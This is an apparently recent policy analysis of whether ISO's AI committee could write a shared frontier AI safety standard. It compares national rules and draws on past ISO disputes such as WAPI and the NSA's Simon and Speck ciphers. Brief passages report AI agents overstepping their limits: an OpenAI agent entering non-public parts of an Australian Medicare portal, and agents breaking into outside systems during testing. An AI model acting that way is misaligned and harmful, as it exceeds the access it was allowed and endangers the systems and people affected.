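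The United States and China could not agree on a name for their AI dialogue. The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's foreign ministry calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Their agendas differ too. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying in a speech on 10 November that he expected the countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the item closest to a shared standard, and China's public summary of the September agreement left it out.

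The incident channel is further from working than Bessent's speech suggested. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes it as an agreement in principle to explore a mechanism and says its scope is still unclear. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Neither government has published such a threshold or named the officials who would staff the channel. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worries that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

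An ISO document could help with Triolo's first step. SC 42 is already working on what an AI incident report should contain, and if developers in both countries kept records in the same format, their governments could at least compare them directly.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures.

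The leaders' meeting was separate from the formal round of talks due that month. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, reported that both sides had confirmed the round for 27 November. Whether the talks took place remains unconfirmed.

The dialogue so far is weak evidence that the two countries could agree on a detailed text. It does show that neither treats AI as a pure contest, even though Trump said after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins". The earlier two-country game helps show why this matters. A's text is worth 3 to A and 2 to B, the compromise is worth 2.6 to each, and no deal is worth 1 to each. Now suppose that each government also resents its rival's gains and subtracts a fraction *k* of them from its own.

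| Outcome | Worth to B | With *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt A's text | 2 − 3*k* | 0.2 |
| Both adopt the compromise | 2.6 − 2.6*k* | 1.04 |
| No deal | 1 − *k* | 0.4 |

With these numbers, B refuses A's text once *k* is greater than one-half, but both countries prefer the compromise to no deal until *k* reaches 1, a pure contest in which the compromise has no advantage. Rivalry can therefore rule out one side's text while leaving a balanced one acceptable to both, which is a strong reason not to hand China a finished American draft.

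### The European Union

The EU has the most developed law. Under the AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". This threshold determines which developers face extra duties, but it does not define an acceptable level of danger. Those developers must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can order its own evaluation, demand safeguards, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

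A code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Developers that sign it define their own risk tiers and decide in advance how much risk they would accept. They must not continue with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. Independent outsiders must test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified testers and found none. Developers must submit an initial incident report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days allowed if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

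Developers don't have to sign the code, but signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

An ISO certificate has no comparable status. A standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission requests it from the European standards organisations, they adopt it, and the Commission accepts it and cites it in the Official Journal. The organisations may adopt an ISO text, but it carries no presumption until the Commission cites the European version.

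The content of ISO/IEC 42001 is also a problem, because it lets an organisation manage risk in light of its own objectives, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights regardless of those objectives. The European organisations have therefore been drafting a separate quality-management standard, prEN 18286, for the Act's high-risk AI systems. The Commission's 2023 request did not cover general-purpose models. A frontier standard written in ISO would need a new request and probably some European additions, roughly as happened when the EU rebuilt its eco-audit scheme around ISO 14001.

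The European Commission seems open to working with others. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the European Parliament in September that she would invite frontier developers to discuss how the EU could help them "pace the frontier", and would work with Canada and Britain on model evaluation and AI security. But the Commission has no vote in ISO. Germany, France and the other member states each vote through their own standards bodies, which often disagree.

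### Britain, Australia and India

The British government prefers standards and voluntary testing to a frontier AI law. In September a parliamentary committee on human rights called the existing rules "patchy and confused". It wants new legislation, an independent oversight body and a legal basis for the AI Security Institute. Fladgate describes Anthropic's decision not to submit Mythos 5.1 for British testing before release as a first for a major model. That decision has strengthened the case for making such tests compulsory. BSI, which votes in ISO, is independent of the government and has a long record of turning British standards into international ones, so it could easily be more enthusiastic about a frontier standard than the government is.

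Australia, by contrast, announced on 10 November that it would legislate for frontier AI companies operating in the country, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the six duties companies would have: to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, rapidly notify the government of incidents, publish a safety and security framework, and respond to updated standards as technology changes.

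The Australian government has not published a bill, so it is unclear which companies these duties would cover, what would count as a serious risk, or what "rapidly" would mean. It calls the planned rules the AI Standards, although they would be law. An international standard could still influence them, because Australia's AI Safety Institute would advise the regulator as global standards evolve.

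A review of the OpenAI break-in, published the same day, explains much of the government's interest in incident reports. The agent had entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics portal, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. The government considered OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider compulsory reporting, within a time limit, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. It will also explore legal protection for companies that report near misses, which could matter a great deal because a company that fears prosecution has a reason not to report them. Standards Australia, the country's ISO member, is a non-government body and doesn't have to follow the new policy.

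India has a large technology industry but no frontier developer. Its *AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025 favour voluntary measures and existing laws over a new AI act, and propose a national database of AI incidents. According to Lehane, India also joined the G7 countries this year to discuss an international framework with the heads of frontier labs. The Bureau of Indian Standards, a statutory body under a government ministry, votes for India in ISO, where India has previously opposed texts that it feared would harm its exporters. A frontier standard would impose few direct costs on Indian developers. India is more likely to worry that foreign developers will use the standard to decide who gets access to their models, or that later versions of the standard will cover companies that build on those models.

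### Five matters compared

The table covers laws, official guidance and announced plans. It includes California because its law is much more specific than the accord.

| Government | Risk thresholds | Outside evaluation | Incident reports | Security of model weights | Power to halt work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US accord | None | Auditor or evaluator checks controls | To a board committee | No specific promise | None for government |
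| California | Developer sets and publishes them | Developer discloses how it uses outsiders | To the state in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Developer describes its protection of unreleased weights | "Kill switch" under study |
| China | Graded levels in guidance | Security assessment and registration for some public services | Within hours for larger cybersecurity incidents | Theft listed as a risk in guidance | Regulators can suspend public services |
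| EU | Developer sets them under the code | Outside tests under the code, with exceptions | To the EU's AI Office in 2 to 15 days | Legal duty | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Britain | None in law | Voluntary, by the institute | No frontier duty | No frontier duty | No frontier power |
| Australia (planned) | Undecided | Companies must allow it | To the government, "rapidly" | Security controls required | Not announced |
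| India | None in law | Voluntary | Database proposed | No frontier duty | No frontier power |

Few governments are willing to name a level of capability that no developer may exceed. They differ most clearly on the power to halt work. The EU and China have this power over products on the market, while the White House has not sought it. Even the EU's power mainly covers whether a model may be sold in Europe, so a developer in California could keep training a model that the EU had barred from sale.

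### Whether the documents agree more than the speeches

Supporters of a shared standard can reply that officials disagree most about things a management-system standard wouldn't contain. The White House accord, for example, already resembles a one-page management-system standard. Its internal controls correspond to ISO's operation clause, its checking team to internal audit, its board committee to leadership and management review, and its promise to fix problems to improvement. A president who dislikes regulation signed it, along with six companies.

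Imagining a requirement on each of the five matters and checking it against the texts helps show how much this overlap is worth.

A clause requiring developers to set and justify risk thresholds before testing would fit well in a shared standard. California and the EU's code already require developers to set their own thresholds, Australia's planned safety frameworks could include them, and the Chinese guidance takes a similar approach by grading risks. American delegates could object because the accord leaves thresholds out, but the largest American developers already do what the clause would require.

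Incident reporting is also manageable, because the texts differ mainly over who receives a report and how soon. A standard could require a developer to record every serious incident, investigate it and report it to whichever authority the law names. In the United States, that authority would for now be a state government.

The same approach works for halting a release. Every government could accept a requirement that someone inside the company has the authority to stop one, whatever it thinks about giving regulators that power. The EU and China would keep their legal powers, and the United States wouldn't need to create any.

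Outside evaluation is harder, because the texts use similar words for different tasks. Under the accord, an outsider checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", which an auditor could do from records without using the model. Illinois requires independent verification of a developer's disclosures, which may also be mostly a matter of checking records. Australia wants companies to allow evaluation of the models themselves, and the European code requires outsiders to test them. A committee could quickly agree on the phrase "independent evaluation" and then argue at length about whether the evaluator gets to use the model. If the standard only requires a check of records, certification will provide little evidence about whether the model is dangerous.

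Every developer and government wants to prevent the theft of model weights, but an auditor can only confirm that security is good by seeing how it works. Each country could use its own cleared auditors, as governments do with defence contractors, so that an American auditor would certify American developers and a Chinese auditor Chinese ones. Foreign governments would then have to accept the certificates without seeing most of the evidence, which is tolerable among allies but would be hard for Washington and Beijing to accept from each other.

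Three of the five matters therefore look negotiable in a management-system text, and outside evaluation looks negotiable if the requirement is weakened somewhat. Weight security involves a problem of trust that better wording won't solve. The companies' behaviour supports the more hopeful view. Four of the accord's six signatories (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) had already accepted the European code's chapter on safety and security, which covers all five matters in far more detail.

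The reply is still too strong if it assumes that the White House would accept whatever the accord leaves out. The accord doesn't forbid a clause on thresholds, but the White House may have left thresholds out precisely because it didn't want them. Some of the overlap also comes from vague wording, since almost anyone can support "robust internal controls" until a committee has to decide what a company must do to have them. A government can also accept every clause and still object to ISO writing them. The speeches matter most on this last point, because a president who campaigns against "globalist regulation" could oppose an international text that requires little more than what he has already signed.

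## Whether national disagreement could block the standard

A country that dislikes a shared frontier standard can try to stop SC 42 from opening the project, defeat a draft, or get every firm requirement removed by threatening a negative vote. If those fail, it can still ignore the standard once ISO publishes it. The number of allies it needs depends on the method.

| Method | Opponents needed if all 49 P-members of SC 42 vote and nobody else does |
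|---|---|
| Refuse to open the project | 17 |
| Defeat a final draft | 13 |
| Empty the text | No fixed number, but a credible threat to reach 13 helps |
| Ignore the published standard | One, for its own territory |

Several ISO and IEC disputes that China or the United States lost show how well each method works.

### China's wireless security proposal

In 2003 China issued its own standard for securing Wi-Fi, called WAPI, which governs how a laptop and a network identify each other and encrypt their traffic. The original Wi-Fi security was badly flawed, and the IEEE, the engineers' association that writes the main Wi-Fi standards, was preparing a different fix, 802.11i. China announced that every wireless device sold there would have to support WAPI, but it had disclosed the details to only 11 Chinese companies, so foreign firms would have had to partner with one of them. After American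 officials objected, China shelved the requirement in 2004. It also submitted WAPI to ISO.

China and ISO clashed over procedure before anyone voted. In February 2005 the Chinese delegation walked out of a meeting in Sulzbach, Germany, because ISO had moved WAPI to a slower track. InformationWeek reported that China accused ISO of favouring the IEEE. ISO and IEC eventually sent WAPI and the IEEE proposal to fast-track ballots at the same time.

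Voting ended on 7 March 2006. IT World Canada, citing an ISO statement, reports that WAPI lost by eight votes to 17, while 802.11i won by 24 to three. InformationWeek gives 22% support for WAPI and 86% for 802.11i. These percentages don't match the counts, perhaps because they cover a different group of voters, but WAPI lost heavily on either set of figures. ISO's approval tests allowed at most six negative votes out of the 25 cast on WAPI, so China would have had to win over 11 of its 17 opponents.

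National bodies complained that China had developed WAPI in secret and had not disclosed an encryption algorithm, and that WAPI didn't appear to work with existing Wi-Fi equipment. China declassified the algorithm in January 2006, when the ballot was already well under way. Some members also mentioned intense lobbying. New Zealand's national body opposed WAPI but thought parts of it could be valuable in future standards.

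China contested the result. InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat* reports that the Chinese standards group behind WAPI accused the IEEE of misleading ISO's members and said it had 49 pieces of evidence. ISO and IEC dismissed China's appeals and published 802.11i that July.

In 2009 China proposed WAPI again as an optional alternative. The United States and Britain voted no, but China, South Korea, the Czech Republic, Switzerland and Kenya supported the project and promised to take part, which was enough to open it. IEEE 802, the committee responsible for the Wi-Fi standards, replied that China's evidence did not show serious security loopholes in the existing standards. The two sides couldn't resolve the comments, and China withdrew the proposal in late 2011. Opening a project therefore achieves little if its main opponents are also the people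 who know most about the subject.

The China National Body also told ISO's committee that it would not adopt the winner, 802.11i, as a Chinese standard, and from 2009 China required phones with Wi-Fi to support WAPI as well. But people in China rarely use WAPI. Phones have to connect to networks in other countries, so manufacturers had a strong reason to support ordinary Wi-Fi whatever the Chinese national standard was. A frontier AI model works just as well if its developer ignores a safety standard, so a refusal by China or the United States would damage an AI safety standard much more than China's refusal damaged Wi-Fi.

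The dispute continued after the WAPI proposal failed. In a 2017 letter, IEEE 802 acknowledged that China had raised security concerns in a significant number of later ballots. The IEEE had usually replied that it knew of no specific defects and asked for technical details. In 2022, 16 years after the WAPI vote, the chair of the IEEE's Wi-Fi group was still answering Chinese comments in submissions to ISO's committee (Stanley, 2022).

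### The American ciphers

The United States lost a similar fight over Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers that its National Security Agency (NSA) published in 2013. The agency designed them for devices with very little computing power. They scramble blocks of data by repeating the same operation in rounds, and adding rounds makes them safer but slower.

The US national body proposed the ciphers in late 2014 for an ISO/IEC standard on lightweight encryption. Russia and the United States supported the proposal in the first consultation, while Germany and Norway objected. Many of the experts didn't trust the NSA, which had designed the ciphers. The agency had earlier promoted Dual-EC, a random number generator that many cryptographers believe it weakened on purpose so that it could read other people's messages.

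In a document for the committee, NSA attested that it knew of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit the ciphers. But its designers, who also edited the ISO draft, at first refused to explain their design. In 2017 they published a rationale, in which they claimed that every version had a security margin above 25%, meaning the best known attacks left more than a quarter of the rounds unbroken. ISO experts recalculated the margins from figures in the same document and got as little as 12.5%. The designers replied that the experts had misread a deliberately cautious estimate. They would not say whether they knew of unpublished attacks.

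They did make concessions by removing the versions with smaller blocks. The ciphers' main selling point was efficiency, which the designers had usually demonstrated with those versions. Removing them made the proposal less useful and won hardly any votes.

| Draft | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Second, later in 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Third, early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

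The second draft met the two-thirds test for the committee stage, but the same votes would have failed the one-quarter test at the next stage. When the working group met in Wuhan in April 2018, eight of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, four wanted another draft and four abstained. The group's stated reason was that the designers had refused to disclose enough about their work. The votes are clear, but most of the public detail about these meetings comes from experts who opposed the ciphers, so the NSA may have had better arguments than their accounts suggest.

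On the first draft, 26 countries abstained, more than the 23 that voted. Many national bodies have no experts who can judge a cipher, and even more will have none who can judge a test for dangerous AI capabilities. If only SC 42's 49 P-members took part in the final vote on a frontier standard and 26 of them abstained, six opponents could defeat the draft instead of 13, so China or the United States would need only five allies to block it.

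A proposal that one ISO committee rejects can still end up in an ISO standard. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* notes that in November 2018 ISO published two standards for using the rejected ciphers, Simon and Speck, in radio-frequency tags.

### When a country keeps its own companies away

American export rules damaged standards work in a different way, apparently unintentionally. In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, so anyone sending the company American technology needed a licence. Engineers on standards committees routinely share technical information, and telling a Huawei engineer how something works could count as an export.

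The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) gives the history. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, quickly issued a temporary licence that covered work on 5G standards. In June 2020 it replaced this with a rule that let companies share some technology with Huawei in standards organisations, but not with the other listed firms. American companies were unsure what they could say in meetings those firms attended, and stopped sharing information. Standards bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to meet.

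The bureau extended the exemption to many more listed firms in September 2022, but this still left out more than 400 entities that the government had listed under other provisions since the 2020 rule. An amendment on 18 July 2024 covered them too, more than five years after the Huawei listing. The bureau had concluded that the harm to national security from America's absence from standards work far outweighed the risk of sharing the technology involved.

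A future administration could tighten the rules again, and the exemption covers only low-level technology and software plus some encryption. Delegates negotiating who must approve a model's release don't need to share anything sensitive, but a group writing tests for hacking ability might want to share methods the exemption doesn't cover. The rules could therefore hamper the test standards more than the management-system standard.

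### The AI standard both countries adopted

SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001 between 2020 and 2023, while those export rules were still confusing American companies. ANSI's *Using AI Responsibly* (2023) put the subcommittee's membership at 63 countries and emphasised the leading American role, but did not report how any country voted. Countries' later actions are better evidence than their votes, because a national body can vote for a text and then ignore it.

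The American committee INCITS (2024) adopted an identical version of ISO's standard as a national standard. China followed on 28 November 2024. State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 45081-2024* (2024) lists Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Ant among the drafters and describes minimal editorial changes to ISO's text, such as a shorter title. It is a recommended standard, so companies don't have to use it. European countries are adopting the text too, and SIST's *Information technology* (2026) records its publication in Slovenia in May. American companies and Huawei therefore have practically the same standard available at home, which would have been hard to predict from the politics of those years.

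WAPI and the NSA's ciphers each belonged to one country, and each involved secrets that other countries had to take on trust. ISO/IEC 42001 had neither problem. It also required much less, because it lets a company decide for itself which AI risks are unacceptable. Neither government had to accept a clause that could stop its leading developer from releasing a model. The standard's adoption is therefore good evidence that the two countries can share a management-system standard, but only weak evidence that they would share a strict one.

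China also has a stake in ISO's other work on AI. 南方都市报's *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准，涉及数据治理、人机交互等关键领域* (2026) reported in November that China was leading work on 78 international AI standards. A country with that many projects needs other countries' votes, and could lose some of them by blocking someone else's project.

National disagreement seems unlikely to prevent every frontier standard. Opponents probably couldn't stop SC 42 from opening a project unless China and the United States both lobbied against it. A draft could well be voted down if delegations saw it as belonging to one country, or if it depended on evidence that its drafters wouldn't share. The most likely outcome is an approved text with the hard clauses removed, because that lets every delegation claim success. Some governments would ignore even that text.

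### Thresholds without a common number

ISO's rules keep limits out of management-system standards, so such a standard can at most require each developer to set and justify its own risk thresholds. Critics can reasonably object that the purpose of the standard was to set a limit. If a developer may choose the level at which it has to stop, it can choose one that its next model won't reach.

The dispute over the ciphers Simon and Speck suggests that a duty to justify design choices can still be useful. No rule fixed how many rounds a cipher must have, but once the designers had published their reasons, outside experts could compare the claimed security margin with the designers' own figures and object. Developers of frontier models rarely explain their thresholds today, so outside experts usually can't check them this way.

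Justifications are more useful if developers have to express them in comparable terms. Suppose Developer A holds back any model that raises an unskilled attacker's chance of breaking into a hospital network from 1% to more than 2%, and Developer B holds one back only if the chance rises above 10%. Either threshold might sound sensible in a policy document, but if there are 1,000 attempts a year, Developer A is accepting up to ten additional break-ins and Developer B up to 90. A standard could require both to publish their estimates and the assumptions behind them, and leave it to regulators, insurers or hospitals to decide which number is too high.

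The cipher experts understood the subject as well as anyone outside the NSA, and they could vote no. An auditor of a frontier developer may lack both advantages. A certifier who checks only that a justification exists will pass Developer B. A clause on thresholds is therefore mostly paperwork unless the developer must publish its reasoning, or at least show it to someone competent to reject it.

A pilot could settle much of this before SC 42 finishes a draft. Several audit teams would review the same threshold justifications, including a few deliberately bad ones. If most teams caught the bad ones and broadly agreed about the rest, the clause would be enforceable. If not, governments that want real limits should put them in law and expect less from certification.

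### Whether states or rival institutions cause more delay

The longest delay in the record came from a rival institution, the ILO, whose claim to workplace safety helped keep ISO from starting a standard for about 14 years. National opposition to Simon and Speck lasted three and a half years and ended one proposal in a field with plenty of other ciphers. The argument over WAPI lasted nearly seven years from the walkout to the withdrawal, but ISO had an international standard for Wi-Fi security after little more than one year.

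The comparison between rival institutions and states relies heavily on a single case, and the two categories overlap. The ILO had no vote, so it needed national bodies to vote its way. China's opponent over WAPI was partly the IEEE, a private body that lobbied for its own widely used standard. A rival institution seems most dangerous before a project starts, when members can argue that another body is already doing the work. States matter more once there is a text to vote on.

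An ISO standard for frontier AI could face rivals of both kinds. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning doesn't have the claim on other governments' loyalty that the ILO has. It could hinder an ISO standard if its founders told American delegates to wait for its rules, or help if they offered ISO a draft. The World AI Cooperation Organization that China has proposed should worry ISO's supporters more, because China would be sponsoring a rival to ISO while also voting in ISO.

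The list of known opponents in a proposal for a frontier standard should give an early sign of which past case is the better guide. It is the workplace safety delay if the opponents think another organisation should do the work, and WAPI and the ciphers if they object to particular clauses.

### Is ISO fast enough?

Suppose SC 42 approves a project in January 2027. The date of publication depends on which precedent it follows.

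| Pace | Months | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year schedule | 36 | January 2030 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, from approved project plan to publication | 38 | March 2030 |
| ISO's deadline with the longest extension, then final vote and publication | About 51 | About April 2031 |
| Workplace safety, June 2013 to March 2018 | 57 | October 2031 |

The workplace safety project took more than 50 months to reach the approval stage, which the current 48-month limit would not allow. A date in late 2031 is still possible if the committee misses the deadline and has to start again, or if the project begins late. January 2027 is an optimistic start, because the justification study comes first, and ISO/IEC 42001 took six months to go from an approved study to an approved project plan.

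The people who run SC 42's meetings know that speed is a problem. Ler reported that Ng Cher Pong, who heads Singapore's digital regulator, opened the April 2026 meeting with three priorities for AI standards, including keeping pace with the technology.

The fast track would be quicker. Britain's information security code took 14 months from submission to publication. At that pace, if INCITS finished its frontier framework and the parent committee accepted it for the fast track in January 2028, the standard would be published by March 2029. But Britain then had to let its opponents help rewrite the code, and China's fast-track proposal lost outright. An American draft on frontier AI could easily meet the same resistance from China, and probably from others.

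Whether 2030 is too late depends on the clause. A requirement that someone outside the product team be able to stop a release will make as much sense in 2031 as it does now, but a list of hacking tests from 2027 will be useless by then. ISO's rules already put such tests in separate documents, which SC 42 should be ready to revise often.

Even so, ISO is too slow to be the main protection against models released in 2027 and 2028, so laws, contracts and the smaller groups' standards will have to fill that role. If SC 42 hasn't opened a project by the end of 2027, the three-year schedule would put publication in 2031, and waiting for ISO will be hard to justify. Progress on Singapore's testing proposal will also help show how fast ISO can move, because a committee that is slow to finish a technical specification will also be slow to finish a more contentious text.

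### A standard without China or without the United States

A country can stay out if it votes no, if it refuses to adopt the text at home, or if its developers don't seek certificates. The developers' choices matter most for safety. Anthropic, for instance, could get a certificate because European customers or regulators wanted one, even if ANSI had voted against the standard and the White House disliked it. American companies already sign European commitments that their own government hasn't made.

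A frontier standard would therefore be useful without the American government's support if American companies used it. If they didn't, it would cover very little of frontier AI, since they train most of the leading models. The White House could discourage them, for example by treating an ISO certificate as a foreign regulation, but it would have to put real pressure on companies that had good commercial reasons to seek one.

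A standard without China would still cover most frontier models. Its weakness is that it would not cover the capable Chinese models that people can download and run without the developer's safeguards. If the best downloadable models stay only about four months behind the closed American ones, a safeguard on an American model won't keep a dangerous ability from criminals for much longer than that.

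A delay of a few months helps defend against cyberattacks. A software company can fix the flaws that a new model finds, and a hospital can install the fixes, if they hear about the danger in time. Early warning to defenders is therefore unusually valuable in a standard that China doesn't use. The delay helps less against biological weapons, because vaccines and better screening of DNA orders take much longer to put in place.

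A standard without China is worth writing, though it would protect people better against some dangers than others. Keeping Chinese delegates in the working group would help even if the Chinese government decided not to adopt the standard, since a Chinese developer that wanted foreign customers could still use a text its country had helped to write. If the best downloadable models catch up with the closed ones, a standard that leaves them out will lose most of its value, so that gap is the main evidence to watch.

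### Which clauses look agreeable now

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council heard from the scientist Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Anthropic head Dario Amodei. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Altman asked for accurate, rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

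None of the three represents a government, but incident reporting also appears in European and Californian law, Australia's plans and the American talks with China. Incident reporting is therefore the best candidate for early agreement. Countries will probably accept a clause more easily if companies can show that they comply without revealing sensitive information to foreigners. The judgments in this table are based on that criterion and on current national positions.

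| Clause | Agreeable now? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Record and investigate serious incidents in a common format | Yes | Defining "serious" |
| Name someone who can stop a release | Yes | Companies may pick someone with no real independence |
| Assess a stated list of dangers, including biological weapons and cyberattacks | Probably | China may want to add political content |
| Set and justify risk thresholds before testing | Probably | The White House left thresholds out of its accord |
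| Have an independent auditor check the records | Probably, with domestic auditors | Foreign governments may not trust the certificates |
| Cover models that only the developer's staff use | Doubtful | China's rules on public AI services exempt them, and developers guard them closely |
| Let outside experts test the model | Doubtful | Who gets access, and who sees the results |
| Show foreign auditors how the company protects its model weights | No | Espionage |
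| Stop at the same level of capability | No | ISO's rules exclude it, and few governments have proposed a level |

The clauses that countries may not agree on, such as coverage of internal models, matter more than the ones they would accept easily. OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during testing, before any customer had the model, so a standard that covered only released products would miss some of the most worrying incidents so far. Supporters should be willing to compromise on much of the wording elsewhere to keep internal models in scope.

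Outside testing might become acceptable if domestic testers used a shared method and told foreigners only whether the developer had met its stated threshold. American and Chinese testers could start to build trust by running the same harmless test on the same downloadable model and comparing results. This would cost little, and neither side would have to open a secret model to the other.
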